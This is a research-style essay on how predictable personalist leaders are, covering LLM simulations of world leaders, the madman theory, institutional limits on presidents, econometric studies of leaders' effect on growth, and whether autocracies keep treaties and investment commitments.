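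Governments have long wanted such predictions. Before the 1978 summit with Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, President Jimmy Carter asked the CIA to leave him "steeped in the personalities" of both men, according to CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage*. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025) reports that the agency now has a chatbot that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers, but gives no figure for how often the chatbot is right.

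The company Anadyr Horizon has built what it calls digital twins of world leaders. Its co-founder Arvid Bell says the software could have predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to NDTV's *Ex-Harvard Professor Says His AI Can Predict The Next War*. Bell made this claim after the invasion, and a language model trained on text from after 2022 also has the benefit of hindsight, because its training data covers the invasion. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) describes the same problem in finance, where a test on old news can't separate a model's ability to interpret the news from its memory of what happened next.

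Researchers have measured the accuracy of simulations of legislators, ordinary people and one committee. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, gave a model each member's old tweets and had it write new ones answering twenty questions about a bill. They then predicted the member's vote from the votes of colleagues whose simulated answers were similar. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) describes a similar exercise using members' personal attributes. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports on digital twins of ordinary people, each based on one person's survey answers. Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, simulated the debates of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates.

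| Whose decisions | Simulation's score | A simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress, 13 bills | 0.87 (median accuracy) | Following the party line sometimes did better |
| Members of the European Parliament | 0.793 (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.762, from the tone of each group's main speech |
| Ordinary people, 164 outcomes | 0.748 (closeness to the real answer) | 0.734, with no information about the person |
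| Federal Open Market Committee, 2023–2024 | 93.75% | 56%, by always predicting no change |

The scores for legislators look good, but much of that accuracy comes from party loyalty. The simpler method for the European Parliament was also given each member's group. Helm and colleagues' method requires the votes of most other members on the same bill, and there is no equivalent for a president deciding alone. Both studies of legislators used versions of Llama 3, a 2024 model family far behind today's best, so newer models may do better.

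The results for individuals are more discouraging. Knowing a person's detailed survey answers raised accuracy by only 0.014. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a correlation of just 0.20 between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitated. The best result in the table is for a committee that decides on a fixed schedule, follows published economic data and explains its reasoning. That result comes from past meetings, whose outcomes the model may have memorized, but it is still a reason not to assume that one person is always easier to predict than a committee of twelve.

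Simulated leaders may also take on the temperament of the model that plays them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, had models play characters from books and scripts, then repeated each decision without the character description. In three-quarters of the choices, the model's default was already one the character would accept. When they differed, the model's default was to hold back where the character would have pressed on. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three models play both sides of nuclear crises between fictional states, and each model kept a distinctive style whichever state it played.

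Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, had an AI system play Russia against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic crisis game. The system applied coherent pressure, including economic coercion and deniable operations. But it was poor at modelling leadership psychology and the volatile, personality-driven decisions that NSI, which published the report, considers characteristic of Russia in a crisis. A simulated leader would be most useful for predicting those decisions.

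Adding more detail to the prompt may not solve this. In *Decoding the Human Factor*, Yellin, Ezra and colleagues (2026) found that models told to imitate one person tend to drift out of character and make limited use of longer descriptions, so they trained a model on individuals' choices instead. But a model trained on public sources learns the image that a politician's advisers have manufactured, as Garely points out in *Has China cloned your congressman?*

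*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) has a better test design. It covers 1,260 AI policies, gives models only evidence dated before each decision, and scores their predictions of whether the policy passed. A similar test for leaders' decisions would need to use events from after the model's training data ends, because restricting the documents in the prompt does not remove what the model learned in training.

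### Unpredictability as a strategy

Some leaders do not want to be predictable. According to the *madman theory*, a leader who seems irrational can make threats that nobody would believe from a cautious one, such as a threat to start a nuclear war. Richard Nixon hoped to use this reputation to end the Vietnam War. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert so that the Soviet Union would fear escalation and press North Vietnam to make concessions, but North Vietnam did not make them.

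*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2019) was the first statistical test of the theory across many leaders, and it used news reports to measure which of them had a reputation for madness. Such a reputation made it harder to deter challenges in general. Once a crisis had begun, it was sometimes harmful and, under certain conditions, helpful. In a summary for CEIBS, a Shanghai business school, also titled *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus explains that seeming mad makes threats more believable but promises of peace less so. An adversary has little reason to give in if it expects the leader to attack anyway. For AI agreements, this suggests that a reputation for madness could help a leader frighten a rival into negotiating but would make any promise of restraint harder to believe.

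Schwartz's *Madman or Mad Genius* found somewhat more support for the theory. Across five survey experiments, perceived madness brought limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but also significant drawbacks at home that could cancel them out.

In January 2017, days after Trump's first inauguration, McManus, Gerard and colleagues (2017) argued in *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a "Madman" advantage* that a reputation for madness could be counterproductive for him. Hindsight could not have shaped that judgement, but "unlikely to benefit" is too vague to score for accuracy.

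Deliberate unpredictability also limits what a forecaster can learn from a leader's record. Suppose a leader carries out one threat in four, chosen at random. A forecaster who says 25 per cent each time will have an average Brier score of about 0.19, and studying the leader's speeches will not improve it. If the leader instead backs down whenever share prices fall, an observer can learn the pattern and forecast much more accurately. But the threatened governments can learn it too, and will then stop making concessions and wait for the markets to fall. A leader who relies on threats therefore has a reason to break any pattern that becomes well known.

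## The view that institutions and circumstances matter more than the leader

Other observers think the leader explains much less about policy than the two previous views assume. A president inherits a foreign rival, suppliers, a legislature, courts and many officials with settled ways of working, so on this view most people in the same office would end up with similar policies. Bureaucratic states also reverse policies, often after an election, so a reversal alone is not evidence of personal rule.

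### Limits on what a leader can do

American policy on chip-making equipment gives this view some support. Trump's first administration pressed the Dutch government to block a sale of the most advanced chip-making machines to China, and Joe Biden widened the restrictions in October 2022. A forecaster who knew only that the United States and China were rivals would have correctly predicted tighter restrictions under both presidents.

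Supply shortages can push a leader to loosen export controls, as the shortage of rare earth magnets did before the August 2025 chip deal. Any president would have felt that pressure, although Biden seems less likely to have asked Nvidia for 15 per cent of its revenue. China had restricted magnet exports in response to Trump's tariffs, so he had helped to create the shortage that then constrained him.

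Presidents and governors act alone less often when another party controls the legislature. The political scientist Sharece Thrower attributes this to the legislature's capacity to retaliate. Vanderbilt University's *When legislatures can and can’t check executive powers* (2019) describes her research.

In 2025 the Senate removed limits on state AI regulation from the president's main budget bill. Trump later signed an order against the same kind of state rules. *Executive Order 14148*, a guide from the law firm Taft, describes the order as an attempt to replace those rules with a single national framework. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Senate's decision limited what Trump could do even though his goal stayed the same.

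Executive orders also pass through the bureaucracy. In *By Executive Order*, a book discussed by the Cato Institute, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige describes a "central clearance" process in which the White House budget office manages the drafting and departments push for changes. This takes time and bargaining. But it limits a president less than a legislature's vote does, because a president willing to accept a badly drafted order can skip the process.

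### The revocation of Biden's 2023 AI order

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main American policy on AI safety. It provided for AI developers to share safety information with the government and for agencies to study the risks of AI. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders.

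Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI surprised hardly anyone. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), a note by the law firm Wiley, begins "As expected" and says the move had been "previewed for several months". According to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*, Trump's team had signalled during the transition that he would repeal the order because they thought it stifled innovation.

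Nearly all the uncertainty was about the election. Suppose a forecaster in October 2024 gave Trump an even chance of winning and was sure he would revoke the order if he won. The right forecast for revocation was then 50 per cent, which would have a squared error of 0.25. By December the same person could have forecast 98 per cent, with a squared error of 0.0004, without learning anything new about AI policy or Trump's character.

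The base rate alone would have been a poor guide, because a forecaster also had to know that the AI order was one of those Trump planned to revoke. About three quarters of all executive orders have never been revoked, and new presidents usually cancel only some of their predecessor's. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's when he first took office.

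The case supports the idea that ordinary elections cause reversals, but it also fits the argument about veto players. Biden had made the policy without Congress, so Trump could end it the same way. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) makes the general point that later administrations can easily change executive orders. Repealing a safety statute would have required a vote in both chambers, so a statute might have survived the same election.

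Some unilateral policies last. *Persistent Unilateral Action* argues that an order can strengthen the interest groups that benefit from it and soften the opposition, which leaves a later president with less to gain by cancelling it. The Biden administration announced the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute within days of its executive order on AI. The institute outlived the order and was renamed in June 2025. A forecaster who asked only whether the order would survive would have missed the institute's survival.

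### Isolating the effect of a leader

In January 2025 the president and the governing party changed together, so nobody can tell from that case alone how much of the change in AI policy was due to Trump. Economists face the same problem when they ask whether leaders affect growth. They also have to account for the effect of growth on who leads, since voters tend to remove governments in recessions.

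Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They excluded assassinations, which left 57 deaths since 1945 to analyse. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with that in the five years after.

Growth fluctuates anyway, so they needed to know how big a change to expect by chance. Suppose a country's annual growth has variance σ² for reasons unrelated to its leader. The difference between two five-year averages then has a variance of 2σ²/5. Now suppose that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds θ percentage points to annual growth. Replacing one leader with another of unrelated quality adds 2θ² to the variance. Dividing the total by the part due to chance gives

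J = 1 + 5θ²/σ²

*J* would be 1 if leaders made no difference, but Jones and Olken measured 1.31. With σ at 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country 16 per cent richer after a decade. When they repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

The effect came from autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect, although the sample contained only 22 of them. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in countries without political parties and absent in countries with them, as people who emphasise institutions would expect. But China, one of the most dramatic cases, had a ruling party. Its growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards, so a ruling party doesn't necessarily restrain its leader.

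Jones and Olken also looked at policy directly and found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but the evidence for changes in fiscal and trade policy was ambiguous at best. The weak result on trade is more relevant to export controls than the strong one on growth.

A sudden death may disrupt a government regardless of who takes over, and 57 deaths is a small sample. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) therefore studied all leaders, however they left office. They measured how well each country's growth matched the terms of its leaders, then shuffled the order of the leaders while keeping the length of each term, and measured the match again.

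Suppose growth was 5, 5 and 1 per cent in three successive years, with leader A in office for the first two and leader B for the third. Growth in each year equals the average under that year's leader, so *r*², the share of variation that the leaders seem to explain, is 1. If we shuffle the leaders so that B comes first, A's two years become 5 and 1, and *r*² falls to 0.25. A good fit in one country could be chance, but if the true order fits better than most shuffled orders across many countries, the leaders probably made a difference.

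The shuffling matters because even a meaningless list of leaders can seem to explain a lot. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the mayors of American cities, the false terms still accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in employment growth. This happens because cities differ and have their own trends, and any mayor's term, real or false, overlaps with part of a trend.

For national leaders, the true order gave an *r*² of 0.275 and the shuffled orders averaged 0.244. Only three shuffles in a thousand gave a higher *r*² than the true order. Berry and Fowler use simulations to convert the gap in *r*² into an effect, and estimate that leaders account for about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries. A leader one standard deviation above average again adds about 1.5 points. Two quite different methods agree, which is good evidence that leaders matter, though everything else still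 accounts for about three quarters of the variation.

Like Jones and Olken, they found little evidence of leader effects in democracies. They point out that elections may select leaders of similar quality, in which case an unusual president could still have a large effect.

Their results for American governors suggest that a forecaster needs to know more than which party won. Governors affected state revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not income or employment. Removing the average difference between Democrats and Republicans barely changed these estimates, so governors of the same party must differ a good deal in what they do.

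Even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell which ones do. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the contributions to economic growth of 650 leaders who had served at least three years, and could distinguish only about 45 of those contributions from zero. They adapted a method from research on schoolteachers, where an able class can make an average teacher look excellent. The best estimate of a leader's contribution was roughly a sixth of the raw figure, so a president whose country grew three percentage points faster than expected should get credit for about half a point. Using the raw average as the estimate was less accurate than assuming that no leader had any effect.

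Leaders varied more in autocracies, but growth there was also noisier, so autocrats were no more likely than democrats to be among the 45. The same caution should apply to political records. An analyst who sees five policy reversals in a president's first year and attributes them all to temperament is probably making the mistake Easterly and Pennings describe.

### Growth under personalist governments

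These studies compare one leader with the next. Other researchers have studied whether concentrating power in one person changes average growth. Blattman and colleagues report that between 1961 and 2010, annual growth averaged 2.4 per cent in democracies, 2.3 per cent in autocracies with strong institutions and 1.4 per cent in personalist autocracies. A gap of one percentage point a year compounds to 64 per cent more income after fifty years.

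Personalist countries may differ in other ways, so Blattman and colleagues compared each country with itself as its government changed. They allowed for worldwide shocks and for the previous four years of income, because political upheavals often follow a slump. To check that the result did not depend on one dataset, they used eight series for GDP, eight ways of coding autocracy and six measures of personalism. Their main estimates of the first-year difference between personalist and other autocracies were:

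| Measure of personalism | Difference in GDP | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation (posts held, freedom from party and army) | −1.0% or −1.1%, depending on how autocracy is coded | Yes |
| Veto players | −0.9% | Yes |
| Geddes and colleagues' regime label | −0.6% | No |
| Geddes and colleagues' index from eight observable items | +0.1% | No |
| Constraints on the executive | +0.1% | No |
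| Weak legal checks on the executive | +0.2% | No |

Only two of the six measures show a clear growth penalty in these estimates, and the eight-item index shows none. With other GDP series, the regime label usually shows a significant penalty too. But autocracies with strong institutions grew about as fast as democracies on every measure. If autocracy harms growth at all, the harm seems to come from personal rule.

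Bizzarro reached the opposite conclusion in a preliminary draft, *Personalism and the economy*. He expected personalist leaders to be bad for growth but found, "much to my surprise", that they made no difference overall. In autocracies, growth was up to four percentage points faster five years after a personalist leader replaced a party or military one. The gain was only about one point in a simpler regression in the same draft, so the larger figure is uncertain.

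Bizzarro's index depends mainly on how leaders reached power and whom they appointed to the cabinet, while Blattman and colleagues' measures mostly track how few limits a ruler faces, so both results could be right about their own subject. On Bizzarro's index, King Abdullah II of Jordan scores near the top, and China never counts as personalist in data that run to 2015. He matched each of 57 switches to a personalist leader with similar countries that had no such switch. The successful case he uses as an illustration is Turkmenistan after 2006. He codes it as a switch to personal rule, even though the previous president, Saparmurat Niyazov, already had enough personal power to rename a month after himself.

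The results also depend on how governments are classified. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) divides about 170 countries into democracies, autocracies and hybrids of the two, and attributes about 20 per cent lower GDP per head to hybrid government. Blattman and colleagues tested a similar distinction earlier, on data up to 2010, and found that personalism mattered more than whether an autocracy was a hybrid. The average effect of personal rule on growth is therefore still uncertain.

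The evidence about the spread of growth rates is better, although it covers all autocracies together. Almeida and Ferreira found that both the fastest-growing and the slowest-growing countries were more likely to be autocracies. *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, a post on the blog Bet On It, cites their paper's finding that the variance of growth was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies, so the standard deviation was about twice as large. The post also casts doubt on the growth figures from the Communist bloc.

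### What growth data can tell a forecaster

Growth data help show how far to trust a leader's record after someone else takes over. In an autocracy with weak institutions, the death of a leader often changes the country's course, so a forecast based on the old leader's habits should be dropped when that leader dies. The data also indirectly suggest how investors see such governments. Using the power-consolidation measure, Blattman and colleagues found lower private investment under personalist rule but no fall in public investment. Companies may have invested less because they doubted that policy would last, or because they feared riots or the seizure of their property.

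The volatility of economic growth is weak evidence of how predictable policy is. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land and set up a one-party communist state. Someone who expected those policies to continue would have been right for most of his eleven years in power, while the economy collapsed. Conversely, the American governors changed public finances without any visible effect on state income. Harvests and oil prices also affect growth without any decision by the government.

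### Where the three views part

A proper test has to use commitments and forecasts instead of growth. The three views make different predictions on four points:

| | If one-person rule is erratic | If a single leader is easy to read | If institutions and circumstances dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often governments break commitments | More often under one-person rule | Often or seldom, depending on what the leader wants | About equally often when they face similar pressures |
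| Whether reversals follow a pattern | Little pattern that anyone could use in advance | A pattern that fits the leader's habits and interests, and ends with the leader | A pattern that fits elections, court rulings, shortages and rivals' moves, and continues under the next leader |
| Who settles policy in an apparent one-man state | The leader, often without warning | The leader and a small circle | Agencies following routine, in most cases |
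| How forecasters score | Worse, even relative to the base rate | As well or better, especially if they know the leader | About the same on questions of similar difficulty |

No single row is enough to settle the question. A government can reverse itself often and still be predictable, as with the Mexico City policy, so a count of broken treaties or cancelled chip rules has to be combined with a test of whether outsiders predicted the changes.

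Evidence that agencies handle routine policy also needs careful interpretation, because Chinese agencies could draft nearly every AI rule while Xi settles the few matters that most concern foreign governments. A forecaster would then study the agencies to predict labelling requirements, and Xi to predict an agreement with Washington.

Forecasters' scores can also mislead, because organizers of forecasting competitions prefer questions with uncertain answers. If they ask whether Trump will carry out a disputed tariff threat but never ask whether an obscure licensing rule will survive the month, forecasters will score worse on Trump even if he is no less predictable than an agency. A fair comparison would match the questions for difficulty, or measure how much forecasters improve on the base rate for each kind of decision.

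## Do personalist governments keep their international commitments?

Treaties and foreign investments are a good place to start, because researchers have decades of records on which governments broke their word. A change of leader generally puts commitments at more risk in autocracies than in democracies. One study found that the risk to foreign investors rose after a leader left only if that leader had held unusual personal power. The evidence is more mixed on whether personalist leaders break their own promises. One study found that they complied with agreements less than democracies did, but another found that, while in office, they seized foreign companies' property no more often than other autocrats did.

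### Signing and complying

In 2014 Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez found that single-party autocracies cooperated more with other countries than personalist ones did, which is consistent with the arguments about veto players and audience costs. This finding is about how much governments cooperate, so it doesn't directly show whether personalist governments keep particular promises.

Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, studied which governments sign international agreements and which then comply. Governments run by "bosses", leaders who personally dominate a ruling party, were more likely than democracies to enter into agreements and less likely to comply with them. Other kinds of autocracy differed little from democracies, if at all. Earlier researchers grouped bosses with all other autocrats, which may be the only reason they found that democracies keep their word better.

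Governments of every kind, including democracies, were also more likely to sign agreements with bosses than with democracies, but less likely to comply with those with bosses. One plausible explanation is that a government has less reason to comply when it expects the other side to cheat. If Xi Jinping's control of the Communist Party makes him a boss in this sense, a forecaster should lower the odds that Washington complies with an AI agreement with Beijing, as well as the odds that Beijing does.

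### Why compliance rates mislead

It is hard to compare compliance rates because governments choose what to sign. Suppose one government signs only easy treaties, which ask for little that it was not already doing, while another signs hard ones too. The numbers are invented:

| | Easy treaties | Hard treaties | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious government | Signs 10, keeps 9 | Signs none, but would have kept 3 of 10 | 90% |
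| Ambitious government | Signs 10, keeps 9 | Signs 10, keeps 5 | 70% |

The ambitious government is as reliable as the other on easy treaties and more reliable on hard ones, but its overall compliance rate is 20 points lower. A researcher who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that it is the less reliable of the two.

Selection could also make bosses look worse at keeping commitments than they are. They sign more readily, so their record may include agreements that a more careful government would have refused. Chyzh analyses signing and compliance as linked strategic choices, which should reduce this problem. No method removes it completely, because nobody can observe how a government would have treated an agreement it never signed.

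A good record under investment treaties can be very misleading. In these treaties, governments promise not to seize or unfairly tax foreign investors' property, and investors can take them to international arbitration if they break that promise. Arias, Hollyer and Rosendorff report in *Cooperative Autocracies* that up to 2010 the average autocracy had faced fewer than one such claim, and the average democracy almost three. Investors had brought no cases against Belarus, Qatar or Swaziland, but 15 against Canada and 19 against Mexico.

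A country that faces fewer investor claims does not necessarily protect property better. Few people would conclude that property is safer in Belarus than in Canada. Arias and colleagues point out that many of the claims were frivolous. A country with little foreign investment also has fewer investors who could sue, and those who remain may be afraid to.

Autocrats also sign these treaties more often than democratic leaders do, which is odd if they find them harder to keep. Arias and colleagues explain this with a model in which a government promises not to tax a foreign firm above a certain rate. If it takes more, there is a probability π that an independent body orders it to repay the excess, so the government can expect to keep a share 1 − π of that excess.

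Suppose a government is tempted to take an extra $100 million. In a democracy with good courts, π might be 0.8, so the government would expect to keep $20 million. In an autocracy with weak courts, π might be 0.2, so the government would expect to keep $80 million. If an investment treaty raises π to 0.9 in both countries, each government would expect to keep only $10 million. The treaty reduces the expected gain by $70 million in the autocracy but only $10 million in the democracy, so investors' confidence should rise much more in the autocracy.

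The data fit this account. Creditworthiness and bond prices improved when autocracies signed investment treaties, but not when democracies did. Signing also helped leaders stay in power, and it helped autocrats more than democratic leaders. An autocrat can use foreign investment to reward supporters, for example by requiring foreign companies to form joint ventures with them.

An autocrat may therefore keep an investment treaty because it is profitable, so keeping it is weak evidence that the autocrat would keep an unprofitable agreement. A treaty that brings chips and data centres into a country resembles an investment treaty in this respect, but a limit on how powerful a model the country's developers may train gives the leader nothing to hand out.

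### New leaders and new supporters

Many commitments fail after the person who made them has left. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) studies alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 2001. It focuses on cases where a government abandoned an alliance early, because alliances can also end for innocent reasons, such as expiring.

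A new leader who relies on the same groups as the old one, such as the same party or industries, has little reason to change course. A leader who relies on different groups may have a good reason. The study also found that autocracies were more likely to abandon an alliance early after this second kind of change, while in democracies it made no difference.

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the work on alliances to United Nations General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. The data cover countries with more than half a million people from 1919 to 2018. New leaders with different supporters from their predecessors brought more change in all four areas, although for sanctions this is clear only when the United States, which rarely changes its sanctions, is excluded. Democracies were generally steadier than autocracies on alliances,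 UN votes and sanctions, but both changed their trade policies.

Part of the explanation is how many people's support a leader needs. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023) gives rough figures of 50 per cent of voters in a two-party democracy and 5 per cent of the population in an oligarchy, with much smaller groups in military and personalist regimes. If each leader's supporters were a random sample of the population, half of a new leader's supporters in the democracy would also have backed the previous leader, compared with one in twenty in the oligarchy. The larger this overlap, the more of the new leader's supporters want the old policy to continue.

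In practice, leaders do not draw their supporters at random. A dictator who takes over from inside a ruling party may keep nearly everyone who backed the previous dictator. In a polarised democracy, a new leader may keep far fewer than half of the previous leader's supporters. Mattes warns that polarisation and the erosion of democratic norms could end the stability seen in the historical data.

Democracies are also steadier because other people can obstruct a new leader. Trump complained about NATO throughout his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States stayed in. Congress also stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. President Rodrigo Duterte announced that he would move the Philippines away from the United States and towards China, but this did not happen, partly because officials were used to working with the Americans.

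Trade is the exception that matters most for chip policy. Export controls resemble sanctions in that they put pressure on a rival, and democracies have usually kept sanctions in place. But export controls also affect which companies make money, as trade policy does, and companies can lobby a new leader to change them. The historical data don't show which resemblance is stronger, so forecasters should be wary of assuming that chip controls are as stable as alliances.

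In September 2023 Mattes used the theory to forecast the next American president's policies. Mattes expected continuity on trade whoever won in 2024, because both parties were competing for the same blue-collar voters. That forecast did badly, because in 2025 Trump made a large change, using high tariffs to push dozens of countries into negotiations. Mattes also predicted quite a bit of continuity on China, which is harder to score. The rivalry continued, but the August 2025 deal with Nvidia and AMD loosened one of its main policies. Mattes had said that scholars of international relations are "not great at predictions". Two vague forecasts are a weak test, but they show that a pattern across a century of data can fail for one unusual president.

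The evidence from World Trade Organization disputes is slightly different. Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader greatly increased the risk of a new dispute in autocracies but not in democracies, where it may even have reduced the risk. This is compatible with the finding that democracies change their trade policies too, because a government can change its trade policy a good deal without breaking the organisation's rules. Disputes are also an imperfect measure of broken promises, because another government has to file them.

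All these studies compare autocracies in general with democracies. Personalist governments depend on very few people, so in theory a change of leader should affect their policies the most. Testing this requires a measure of each leader's personal power, and only the expropriation research described below includes one.

### Leaving international organisations

A government can also abandon a commitment by leaving the organisation or agreement behind it. In his first term, Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement, the World Health Organization, the Iran nuclear deal and the Open Skies treaty on surveillance flights. But when South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, a court ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country remained a member.

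Autocrats have less need to leave international organisations. IFES, an American organisation that supports elections abroad, argues that they would rather capture a global organisation from within than leave or refuse to join, partly because membership makes their practices look legitimate. Autocrats also do much of their cooperating through private agreements and informal meetings. The absolute monarchs of the Middle East, for example, sign few formal treaties with each other but cooperate in secret.

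Counting withdrawals would therefore make autocracies look more reliable than they are. For example, a government could stay for decades in a future organisation that inspects AI data centres while using its vote to weaken the inspections. It might never strictly reverse its commitment, but other members would get little of what they signed up for.

### Seizures after a leader's death

The best evidence on personalism itself concerns foreign companies. The working paper *Personalist Property* (2023) examines cases from 1950 to 2010 in which autocratic governments forced foreign investors to give up their property, and compares them with the eight-item index of personalism.

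Because an economic crisis can both topple a leader and prompt seizures of property, the researchers followed Jones and Olken in studying leaders who left through illness or accident. They also included leaders who lost power while terminally ill, since omitting them would have excluded some of the worst successions. One was Mobutu Sese Seko of Congo, whose supporters deserted him when he could no longer hide his cancer. The final sample had 86 departures.

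On average, governments seized foreign property in 6 per cent of the years just after these departures, the same share as in other years. But the risk was much higher after more personalist leaders left than after less personalist ones. Each extra standard deviation in the former leader's personalism score raised the chance of a seizure in the years just after a departure by 10.8 to 15.6 percentage points, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Starting from 6 per cent, that would take the yearly risk to between about 17 and 22 per cent.

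A simpler comparison gives a similar result. The risk rose by about 8 to 11 points after leaders with above-median personalism but did not clearly change after the others. In a version of this test that also allowed for permanent differences between countries, the estimate for the more personalist leaders was about the same size but no longer statistically significant.

While leaders remained in office, their personalism made almost no difference to the risk. The paper suggests that two effects may cancel out. A leader with fewer checks can seize property more easily, but also has more to lose by scaring investors away, because such a leader expects to rule for longer and can take a personal share of the profits from foreign investment.

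The researchers describe two ways a succession can lead to seizures. One is that a new leader may need money quickly to pay supporters who have no reason to trust promises of future rewards. Laurent Kabila, who took over from Mobutu in 1997, killed or betrayed several allies and then had to pay the remaining ones up front. He seized the country's only rail operator and in 2000 sold a monopoly on diamond exports for $20 million, which an adviser said was needed for the war. Investors stopped trusting him, and a few months later his poorly paid bodyguards killed him.

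Foreign companies can also suffer when a new leader turns on their local partners. In Azerbaijan, a foreign company called Fondel shared an aluminium business with the brother of Farhad Aliyev, a minister who had risen under President Heydar Aliyev (no relation). Heydar died in 2003 and was succeeded by his son Ilham. In October 2005 the government jailed Farhad Aliyev and his brother, and according to Fondel it began interfering in the company's operations the same month. The new minister may simply have been less keen on private ownership, but he got his job because of the same purge. A deal is therefore not necessarily safe just because power passes from father to son.

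Personalist regimes are also more likely to collapse when the leader dies. They survive 78 per cent of leaders' deaths, compared with 96 per cent for single-party regimes and 95 per cent for monarchies. An anonymous Israeli foreign ministry official quoted in the paper complains of being "surrounded by one-bullet regimes" whose policies can reverse completely when the leader changes. The official makes an exception for Saudi Arabia, where senior princes decide together, but that exception is weaker if Saudi leadership is as personal as The Loop suggests.

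However, a regime's survival does not guarantee that its policies will last. Within weeks of Mao's death in 1976, his successors arrested the Gang of Four, a powerful group of hardliners. The party remained in charge, but power gradually moved to people who reversed much of Mao's economic policy.

The main result calls for caution because it rests on 86 departures and was no longer significant with another measure of personalism, which treats monarchies as highly personal. Comparing leaders above and below the median on that measure still gave an increase of about 8 to 10 points. Given how poorly measures of personalism agree with each other, the evidence supports the direction of the effect fairly well, but not its exact size.

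### What these studies leave out

The studies count international events, such as abandoned alliances, UN votes and seizures of foreign property. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) examines early departures from military coalitions. None of these studies counts reversals of domestic policy, such as a government dropping a safety rule for its own AI developers.

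The expropriation data come closest, but they deliberately leave out gradual changes in regulation, which are hard to define, unless these drove foreign companies out of the country. Leaders also rarely die in office, and the existing data on gradual changes cover too few countries and years to show what happens after such deaths. Other research covers parts of the gap. Thrower's work on executive orders tracks reversals of domestic policy in the United States. *Democracy and Policy Stability* compares countries by how much their fiscal and trade policies fluctuate, but a policy can fluctuate without being reversed, as when a government raises a tariff every year.

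Applying these results to domestic AI rules therefore requires assuming that whatever protects or endangers a treaty does the same for a domestic rule. This is easier to accept for succession, because a new leader who needs to reward new supporters can use domestic rules as well as foreign property to do so. It is harder to accept for the finding that personalist leaders seize no more property than other autocrats, because a leader who breaks a promise to investors may lose their investment but often faces no similar loss for scrapping a safety rule.

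### Reversals by the leader and by a successor

The findings about leaders in office and the findings about succession can go into one rough estimate of how long a commitment will last. Suppose the leader has a chance *r* of reversing a commitment in each year. The chance of getting through *T* years without such a reversal is (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The leader also has a chance *q* of leaving office during the period, and a successor has a chance *s* of reversing the commitment on taking over. The chance of losing the commitment through succession is then *qs*. If the two risks are independent, the commitment survives with probability

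(1 − r)^T × (1 − qs)

Here are three invented governments over two years:

| | *r* | *q* | *s* | Survival if the leader stays | Survival if the leader leaves | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic autocrat | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Democracy | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Steady autocrat | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

The erratic autocrat's commitment has a 0.7 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.06), or 0.46, chance of surviving two years. Almost all the risk comes from the leader's own changes of mind. The steady autocrat's commitment is safer than the democracy's, even though a successor is twice as likely to reverse it, because the autocrat will probably still be in power in two years. If the steady autocrat leaves within that time, the commitment has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving the two years, compared with 63 per cent if the democracy's leader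 leaves.

With these numbers, the steady autocrat is the safer partner only while the chance of leaving office within two years is below 25 per cent, the point at which *qs* is 0.15 for both governments. Many new autocrats are close to that threshold. About half of the autocrats in the data that Escribà-Folch and Timoneda describe had left by about their fifth year, which implies a 24 per cent chance of leaving in any two years if the risk is spread evenly. The steady autocrat in the table is therefore a well-established leader in good health.

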